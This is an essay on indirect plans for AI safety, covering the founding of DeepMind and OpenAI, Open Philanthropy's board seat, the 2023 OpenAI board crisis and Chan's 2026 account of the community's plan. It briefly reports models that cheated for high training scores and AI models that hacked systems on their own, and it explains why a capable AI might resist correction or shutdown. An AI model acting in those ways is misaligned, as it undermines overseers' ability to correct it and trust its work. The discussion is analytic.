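# Indirect plans for making AI safe, and how they turned out

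## What an indirect plan is and how it can be judged afterwards

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing harm on a large scale. Much of it grew out of the fear that people will build machines more capable than themselves and then be unable to correct them or switch them off. In *What's been happening in AI alignment*, the researcher Rohin Shah points out that humans took over the gorillas' habitats, and says that AI systems smarter than humans could become the dominant force on the planet in much the same way. He argues that people who build such systems should have a sound technical reason to expect them to be beneficial, and that no such reason existed when he spoke. He does not claim that catastrophe is inevitable.

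The worry arises because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour as rules. They adjust a neural network repeatedly until it scores well on some measure, and the network can end up with aims that differ from the ones they had in mind. In a weak system this is a nuisance that developers can fix. A system strong enough to plan ahead could have a reason to prevent the fix, because almost any aim is easier to reach if nobody alters the system or turns it off. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend.

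People who know the field well disagree about how much support the theory now has. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that experiments since 2024 have borne it out, and cites models that earned high scores in training by cheating. *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reports on people who have become less worried about AI. One of them, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article still holds that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

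Someone with this fear could use plain advocacy, which means telling the public what they fear and what they want done, such as passing a law. For most of the field's history, its members preferred to work from jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Their plans were indirect, meaning that the first step was to gain a position, a resource or a capability that should serve the goal later, such as a seat on a company's board or a stronger model to study. Each plan came with a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an action should bring about a result.

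The people who chose indirect plans were a small group that most machine-learning researchers scoffed at in the 2010s, and many in the group thought that somebody would build the technology whatever they did. Under those assumptions, a small group does better to work close to the people building the technology than to protest from outside. Indirect planning also had critics within the field. A handful of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) thought that the field spent too much time on theories of impact. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) blames the community for rewarding "too-clever-by-half plans" and think tanks for almost never mentioning extinction to policymakers in plain words.

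### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 70% chance of working, and reaches its goal only if all five work. Its chance of success is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it will probably fail even though each step is likely to work. Suppose also that the first step is certain to do some harm, for instance by speeding up a race between companies. The benefit of success then has to be about six times the harm for the plan to break even on average.

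Political scientists have known this calculation for decades. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied a federal economic development programme that failed in Oakland, California, and in the subtitle they called it "amazing that federal programs work at all". They based this remark on a model that multiplies the chances of all the separate approvals a programme needs. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) criticised the model because its result depends on its assumptions, its probabilities have no empirical basis, and its chain of approvals fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out.

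A well-known attack on such reasoning is *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest research group devoted to the danger from advanced AI. Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about 50% at each, and arrived at 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. At 50% for each of the two remaining stages, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

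Yudkowsky finds three errors in this kind of calculation. The probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier ones succeeded, and people rarely adjust the later probabilities enough. A listed stage may also be optional because there are other routes to the goal. Finally, people tend to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push any plan's estimated chance of success towards zero by dividing the plan into more stages.

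The first error can be large. If two worlds are equally likely, and each of the five steps has a 95% chance in the world that favours the plan and 45% in the other, every step still has a 70% chance on average. But the chance that all five work rises to about 40%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The benefit then needs to be only two and a half times the harm. Second attempts help even more. If the planners can make two independent tries at each 70% step, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the whole chain 62%.

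Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is still correct if the numbers are properly conditional. A participant in a forecasting tournament, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, recalled that the best forecasters there used the method all the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that it can also mislead in the other direction. A plan's defender can raise its estimated chance of success by listing more routes, just as a critic can lower it by listing more stages. For example, five independent routes with a modest 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one works.

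Two further things matter more for AI than the exact product. One is what a plan leaves behind when it fails partway. A plan that stops after step three may still have trained good researchers or put a useful idea into law, which counts in its favour. It may also have left behind a powerful company without the safeguards that steps four and five were meant to supply. The harm then goes beyond the resources spent on step one. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, considers this very important. In the discussion of his history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), he credits MIRI with a plan that "failed gracefully" because its first step was theory, so little harm followed when the theory did not arrive. Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, disputes this because MIRI also meant to build a powerful AI itself and, by his account, was still trying to recruit for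 that some years later.

A plan with fewer steps isn't necessarily more likely to work. Suppose plain advocacy is counted as a single step, "the major governments agree to stop", with a one in twenty chance. The five-link chain, at 17%, is then more likely to succeed. Advocacy also has links of its own, since people have to listen, lawmakers have to act on what they hear, and the law has to work. It does have a real advantage unrelated to the number of links, which is that its first step usually does no harm.

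### A plan with its links written out

People seldom write down indirect plans in full. A valuable exception is *Have we already lost?* (Lawrence Chan, 2026), a series of posts from April 2026 that describes "the plan" of the AI safety community as Chan had understood it in mid-2024. Chan had worked on the plan himself, having helped write the blog post that introduced responsible scaling policies, in which a company ties its progress to tests for dangerous capabilities.

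The plan had three steps. The first was to gain time, chiefly through conditional commitments, in which companies would promise in advance to stop if their tests turned up certain dangers. A much less preferred option was for one careful company to lead the race by enough months that it could use some of them for safety work. The second step was to build AI strong enough to do useful research, but not too strong, and to develop methods for keeping it in check. Those methods could be makeshift, because they only had to work on models that would make researchers two or three times as productive. The third step was to use the AI's work to produce technical and political solutions. Chan thinks this step received the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it".

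The steps rested on assumptions, which are links too. The plan assumed that AI development could not be stopped soon, but that political will for conditional promises was achievable. It also assumed that humans could not solve alignment unaided in the time they had, that fairly weak AI systems could still do much of the work, and that people could state the problems precisely enough to hand them over. These assumptions led people to invest heavily in the AI company Anthropic, steer talent into testing models for dangerous abilities, develop methods that worked on current systems, and prepare harder lines of research for AI to take up later. Chan says that the community largely did these things. One reader objected that this was the plan of one cluster of people around the Constellation research centre, and that others had worked to keep different plans alive. The objection seems right, and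 it limits what we can conclude about the field as a whole from how the plan turned out.

In the second part, Chan described what had gone wrong. He now thought companies were unlikely to keep unilateral promises. Most of the policies that followed Anthropic's were looser, many never mentioned withdrawing a model, and Anthropic had relaxed its own. There was less time than he had hoped, since nobody could now rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028. The most ambitious research programmes had not produced major results. The US administration was openly hostile to "AI safety". Anthropic had employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation in 2024, and by his estimate it now employed most of it, so the community barely existed independently of one company. Some readers thought this last point was exaggerated, at least outside technical research.

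Chan nevertheless answered no to the question in the title. In the third part he lists what had gone better than he expected. Anthropic's best models had caught up with those of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, although Anthropic had less computing power, and plans that relied on a careful company being in the lead looked more plausible than in 2024. Makeshift alignment methods had kept working through more growth in capability than some people had predicted, and he knew of no case in which a model had deliberately sabotaged a company's work. The public distrusted AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. Government testing institutes and company safety teams had mostly survived.

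The result is mixed, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps describes it poorly. The conditional promises, which were the favoured form of step one, largely failed. The fallback of winning by a margin, which Chan had called distant and dispreferred, gained ground. Chan counts Anthropic's success as both good and bad, because it revived one route but took away the field's independence. He could hardly score step three at all. Some of the good news also did not last. That summer, when a reader praised recent progress in technical safety, Ngo replied that the claim seemed "pretty bizarre" after a run of incidents in which AI models had hacked systems on their own. Chan had promised to outline a new plan, and others have since written theirs down. In July 2026 the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published "Plan A", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as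 a road map for the best course they could come up with.

### Five questions for afterwards

Chan's account is useful because a reader can check it line by line. The same check works on plans that nobody wrote out so neatly, given answers to five questions:

1. What did the planners promise, and when?
2. Which links held?
3. What side effects came, including those of steps that worked?
4. What would probably have happened without the plan?
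5. Was the choice reasonable on what people knew at the time?

The date in the first question matters because purposes change over time. A company founded to do one thing can succeed at another, and its founders may then say the second was their aim all along. Side effects come third because success at an early link can itself be the problem. For example, Ngo's central complaint is that the field set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do, whatever their aims) but did more for capabilities.

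The fourth question, about the counterfactual, is the hardest, because people who agree on what happened still disagree about whether AI would have advanced as fast otherwise. It is also the easiest to answer in one's own favour. Ngo observes that the past could always have gone many ways, so anyone with a salary or a reputation at stake can pick the version in which their work helped. In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tests a style of argument by asking how easily a person could use it to justify whatever they had already decided to do. "Somebody worse would have done it" does badly on that test, although it is sometimes true. Advocates face the same difficulty. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* asks whether the Pope and the United Nations would have warned about AI without any safety movement, since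 *2001* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea decades earlier.

The danger with the fifth question is hindsight. Trump's nomination did not show that a low forecast in August 2015 was foolish, as the encyclopedia-style entry *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges; many careful people were surprised. Sensible and reckless bets can each succeed or fail, so a fair critic has to name a better option that was open at the time. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* challenges Ngo on this point. Its author grants that relying on Anthropic could be a mistake "if we had a different plan", but cannot find one. That is a serious reply, though it assumes that people had to do something on that scale, when they could also have done less.

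Even honest people can misremember their part in these events. While writing his history, Ngo reread an old forum post from the small early literature criticising AI companies and discovered that he had voted strongly against it, which he had forgotten. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and the discovery horrified him. Most people who explain what they did have no such record to check their memory against, and many have more to protect. Admissions against interest therefore deserve more weight than people's defences of their own conduct, and an email or a charter from the time deserves more weight than an interview given ten years later.

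The record is also lopsided, because steps that nobody took leave no documents. Buterin advises people who care about safety not to work for a company that speeds up frontier, fully autonomous AI. Someone who followed that advice in 2016 has no model or policy to point to, so histories of the field will mostly cover the achievements and regrets of people who took such jobs. Some good work inside companies is also missing from the record. An employee who talked colleagues out of a dangerous release left nothing for an outsider to count, and may have signed an agreement not to speak of it.

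## Founding a laboratory to keep AI safe: DeepMind and OpenAI

The most ambitious indirect plan was to found a company and build the technology oneself. DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco both began at least partly this way. Their founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the mental work people do, and several of them thought it might end in catastrophe.

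Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave the reasoning in an email to the entrepreneur Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. The collection is good evidence of what the founders wrote, but the two sides chose what to release, some passages are redacted, and it doesn't show what the founders agreed by phone.

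A serious argument for founding a laboratory is that whoever builds AGI first will decide how carefully to test it, what to use it for and who gets the benefits. A worried person who declines to take part leaves those decisions to people who worry less. A leading laboratory also gives its safety researchers the newest systems to study, and governments are more likely to listen to it. OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

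If nobody can stop AI, the argument for founding a careful laboratory is hard to rebut. But for the plan to work, the careful founders must also reach the front of the field without speeding up everyone else, and they must still be careful and in control when the big decisions are made. Most of the safeguards at DeepMind and OpenAI were meant to secure that control.

Altman also wanted to postpone public advocacy. In June 2015 he and Musk were discussing a public letter in favour of regulating AI. Altman suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was running, when he expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

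### DeepMind and Google's promises

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg was the most openly worried of the three about AI. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Legg took part in LessWrong early on and gave talks warning about AGI before the company existed. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen.

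DeepMind got some of its first money through the same circle. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute organised, and through it they met Peter Thiel, an investor who helped fund the institute. Thiel became one of DeepMind's early backers, so people who were unusually afraid of AGI had helped finance a company that aimed to build it.

In January 2014 the founders sold DeepMind to Google for a reported £400 million. They made the unusual request that Google keep the technology out of weapons and set up an ethics board, so that one corporation could not do as it liked with AGI. Google never announced who sat on the board. Later press accounts describe a single meeting, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, after which the board lapsed. Musk took part in the meeting. In June of that year, he had told Altman that he agreed with the plan for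 a competitor.

An ethics board that depends on the buyer's goodwill can do little without it. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal status, partly modelled on non-profit structures, so that no single company would control the most powerful systems. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had little to bargain with, since Google paid for their staff and computers. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computing power.

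DeepMind kept some distance from Google's products until April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other large AI group, to move faster. A defender of the plan can count the merger as a success because Google put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. A founder who takes the danger seriously now directs AI research at one of the world's richest companies, which is close to what the plan called for. But Google can remove him, and by the time of the merger, every arrangement that would have let DeepMind refuse Google something had failed.

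### OpenAI as a counterweight

Fear of DeepMind recurs throughout OpenAI's early emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". People worried about AI had founded DeepMind, and it became one reason for others with similar worries to found OpenAI.

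OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit. The founders wanted its researchers to have no duty to earn a return and the technology to belong to the world. In Altman's first sketch, five people would decide how to use the technology whenever the right use was unclear, and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. In a message that November, he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that employment contracts would refer to this rule. OpenAI later published the message, along with Musk's reply that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

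Openness was a further safeguard, which critics questioned within a week. OpenAI's draft announcement promised to spread AI technology as widely as possible, so that no small group would control it. On 17 December the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay asking whether AI should be open at all, and in January someone sent it to Musk. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarised the objection for his colleagues: if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

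Sutskever largely accepted the point. He answered that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI, that the "Open" in its name meant sharing the benefits, and that publishing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The founders partly disclosed this view. That March, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* acknowledging that giving research away might not be best in the long run. Still, readers of the launch announcement would have taken openness for a principle, and within a month the founders were treating it as a temporary policy to help recruitment.

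OpenAI and DeepMind began competing for staff on the day OpenAI launched. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and he asked Musk whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. When Brockman asked for guidance on further offers, Musk told him to go higher, because they would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". Musk also wanted a significant result within six to nine months. Competing for staff is normal for a new laboratory, but two groups that both wanted AGI to be developed carefully were already pushing each other to move faster.

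### The bill for computers

OpenAI could work as a non-profit only if donations covered its costs. Musk had urged the others to announce a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's account, Musk gave under $45 million and everyone else together gave a little over twice that.

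The shortage began to matter in the summer of 2017. On 12 July Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that computing power now set the pace of AI research. He said OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. Its spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought the total for AGI could stay below $10 billion. This was the first hard test of the non-profit form. The next day Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be right, and that he and Sutskever agreed.

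They then argued about who would run the new company. Musk wanted initial control, which he said would "change quickly", and Brockman understood that he would hardly budge on owning 50–60% of the shares. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They argued that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it should not create a post from which someone could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk called off the discussions nine minutes later and left the board the following February.

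Of the founding principles, the one against control by a single person held up best in its first test, though OpenAI lost its most prominent funder over it. An admission in the same letter deserves extra weight. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

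According to notes by Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Musk eventually thought even several hundred million would be useless. In December 2018 he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

That January, Karpathy had argued that a laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research might be making things worse, since Google could copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale. He and Musk took this as a reason to find far more money, preferably by attaching OpenAI to Tesla. It is equally a reason to stop competing and do only safety and policy work, an option the Charter dismissed in one clause.

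### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's leaders worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. They therefore promised in the Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman sent Musk the draft Charter on 2 April 2018, and OpenAI published it a week later with the promise intact.

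Few companies have ever offered to give up their main business to a rival, but OpenAI's promise to do so has large gaps. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values, how close the rival is and what counts as assistance, and it left the details to "case by case agreements". No outsider can require it to act. The nearest thing to a test has come from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. In July 2026 Musk called Anthropic the current leader in AI, which raises the question of whether OpenAI should by then have been assisting it. OpenAI's defenders can fairly answer that nobody has shown that Anthropic meets the two-year condition, and that the two companies are too close for either to be clearly ahead. But they could give that answer in almost any close race, which is the situation the promise was meant for.

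A few weeks before the draft, Brockman had made a forecast that was easier to check. In a long message to Musk on 31 January 2018, he said he believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Safety was still unsolved in early 2021. In the same message he called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, and wrote that it did not matter who won "if everyone dies". He thought that to keep the high ground, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety.

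Thirteen months later, in March 2019, OpenAI, until then a non-profit, announced a subsidiary that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The cap for the first round was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board would control the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In the draft announcement, OpenAI said it had been unable to raise enough as a non-profit and had feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission.

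This was a real attempt to take the money without handing over control. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. The arrangement was tested most severely in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap on profits. By March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

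### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business that enriched them. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026, and on 18 May the nine jurors rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they found he had sued too late. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

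The American Bazaar lists cut-off dates from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk happened before then. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk called the outcome a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

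OpenAI can't treat the verdict as vindication. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that jurors would have considered whether the founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him if the case had gone further. The emails weaken Musk's personal complaint. He had suggested a for-profit company before OpenAI opened, he had sought control of one in 2017, and Altman sent him the 2019 announcement in advance. The emails do much less to weaken a complaint on behalf of the public, which the founders had set up the non-profit to benefit.

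OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts had come with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind. The second argument may well be true. If so, the founders could not have both things they had originally planned, a counterweight to Google and freedom from financial obligations, and they gave up that freedom to keep the counterweight.

In a recorded interview on 23 July 2026, two months after the verdict, Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then split off from it, and that these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". The transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) mistakenly attributes this quote to the interviewer, but only Musk could have said it, and The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI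 was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reported it as his.

A co-founder's admission that his plan had the opposite effect is valuable evidence, but Musk is not disinterested, because he owns a competing AI company. He went on to say that all roads seemed to lead to acceleration, so one could be sad about it or "join the club". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that his new optimism about AI conveniently serves his interests.

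Events inside DeepMind lend his claim some support. Ngo quotes *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on the company, about the researcher Geoffrey Irving's arrival from OpenAI. DeepMind had paid little attention to language models until Irving urged his new colleagues to catch up. Mallaby writes that "a race for supremacy had begun without DeepMind even realizing it."

### What safety-minded founders brought with them

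Defenders of both companies point out that the founders' worries shaped what they built. Legg started a technical safety team at DeepMind. When OpenAI created its profit-making arm, it had roughly 100 staff, divided among capabilities, safety and policy. These teams gave salaries, computers and colleagues to people who worried about AGI, at a time when most of the profession did not take the subject seriously. An early landmark, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had authors at both Google and OpenAI and presented safety as ordinary machine-learning research.

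Safety staff could sometimes change a decision. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering raising money by selling a digital currency to the public. Altman told Musk that people on the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it, and asked for time to consult everyone. OpenAI dropped the idea within weeks, though the safety team's concerns were not the only reason. Musk also refused to support the sale, to protect OpenAI's credibility.

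The founders' standing has also helped them in public debate. In 2026 Hassabis proposed that the US government set up a body through which the industry would test its models for dangers, and Musk took up the idea and suggested extending it to Chinese companies. Other companies would have been less likely to listen to the same proposal from a critic with no laboratory, though it still relies on the industry to examine itself.

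Many people in the field now accept that AGI is dangerous, and the founders deserve part of the credit for that. But they made building AGI a respectable goal at the same time as they made its risks a respectable subject. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently founded both the safety team and a secretive group working on building AGI, which some employees called the "danger team". Both had trouble recruiting because few of their colleagues yet took the prospect of AGI seriously. Hassabis held almost all the executive power, and Legg seemed to Ngo to have been pushed somewhat to the side.

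## Overseeing a company from its board

People who feared AI but did not want to build it could try to govern a company that was building it. A board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board also controlled a non-profit, so its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to shareholders. Its members would have the legal right to act if the danger became acute.

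### The $30 million seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that counted advanced AI among its main concerns, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

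Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI, including the board seat, rather than from the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought a close relationship with OpenAI would be more useful than any particular line of research, because nobody could plan well ten years ahead. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, serious study of future policy problems and good basic science.

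Open Philanthropy also disclosed some personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they mattered beyond appearances because it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising partners largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI.

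Open Philanthropy planned to ask, before renewing its grant, whether its involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI become a positive force for safety. There is little public evidence on whether it was. One former insider, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked with Karnofsky, wrote in an online discussion that it is hard to tell what difference any single director makes. The insider said Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them. The insider saw almost no chance that the company would have failed to start without the grant, and thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019.

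Others in such discussions were less sure the money was harmless, because this kind of research depends partly on luck and more money buys more attempts. One participant thought the sum was trivial compared with the implicit endorsement, which may have encouraged people worried about AI to work at OpenAI and so speed it up. Karnofsky later told an interviewer that he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable.

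### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023, Karnofsky had left the board, several other directors had left in quick succession, and six remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy.

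The departures made it possible to remove Altman. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered it for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered the Musk trial, reported that Sutskever also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely.

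Toner testified that the independent directors had found out about ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. They were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*; he said he did not benefit from it. McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, according to Piedmont Exedra's summary. Altman denied trying to deceive them and spoke of "misunderstandings", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

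All four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman. On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023).

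Nobody had warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors and that the affair looked to him like "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. OpenAI's executives were no better informed, and at one meeting Murati and others gave the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, saying they would otherwise quit.

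The executives also told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger and did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

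Dario and Daniela Amodei, who by then led Anthropic, took part in the merger call, and Daniela was married to Karnofsky. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about each of these connections at his deposition, and about an October 2023 article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. His testimony does not show that the connections led to the dismissal, but they gave the board's opponents another explanation for it while the directors were saying very little about their reasons.

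Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. Nearly every employee, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire him. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever called his reversal "a Hail Mary" and testified that he had changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company.

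### Legal power and usable power

A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

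So although the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, the crisis did concern whether it ever could, because part-time directors know mostly what the chief executive tells them. Toner and McCauley made this point in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024): "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

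The board failed partly because of poor execution. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most or all of his screenshots had come from Murati, and he said it hadn't occurred to him to check her accounts with the other people involved. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale found that the board had given important parties no notice and Altman no chance to respond. If the directors had prepared their case and explained it on the first day, they might have kept the support of Murati and perhaps much of the staff.

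Even if the board had prepared better, Microsoft would still have been paying for the computers. It had invested $13 billion and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make the staff work for anyone else or keep the technology from Microsoft. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers could have carried on at Microsoft. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella told the court. This weakens Toner's argument about the mission. A non-profit might rightly prefer to close rather than build something dangerous, but closing OpenAI that week would probably have moved the work to an ordinary corporation.

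The safety-minded directors also lost their positions as a result of the attempt. On 18 November, before the outcome was known, one participant in an online discussion of the 2017 grant worried that Altman and Brockman would either start a less careful laboratory or return and remove those directors. They returned, and Altman and Nadella exchanged texts about who should join the new board. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she doubted the new directors had the same kind of safety experience. In the directors' defence, they had used their seats for the purpose that justified holding them, and a board also fails to oversee a chief executive if it distrusts him but keeps him for fear of losing.

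### Paul Christiano and the power to halt a release

Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2017, joined the board in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He had since founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on AI testing for the US government.

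Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and its non-profit parent. But the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, said he would have a vote on its own board and only observe the company's. He would also sit on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The government lost his help with model evaluations, because he agreed to withdraw from all of them in his advisory job there.

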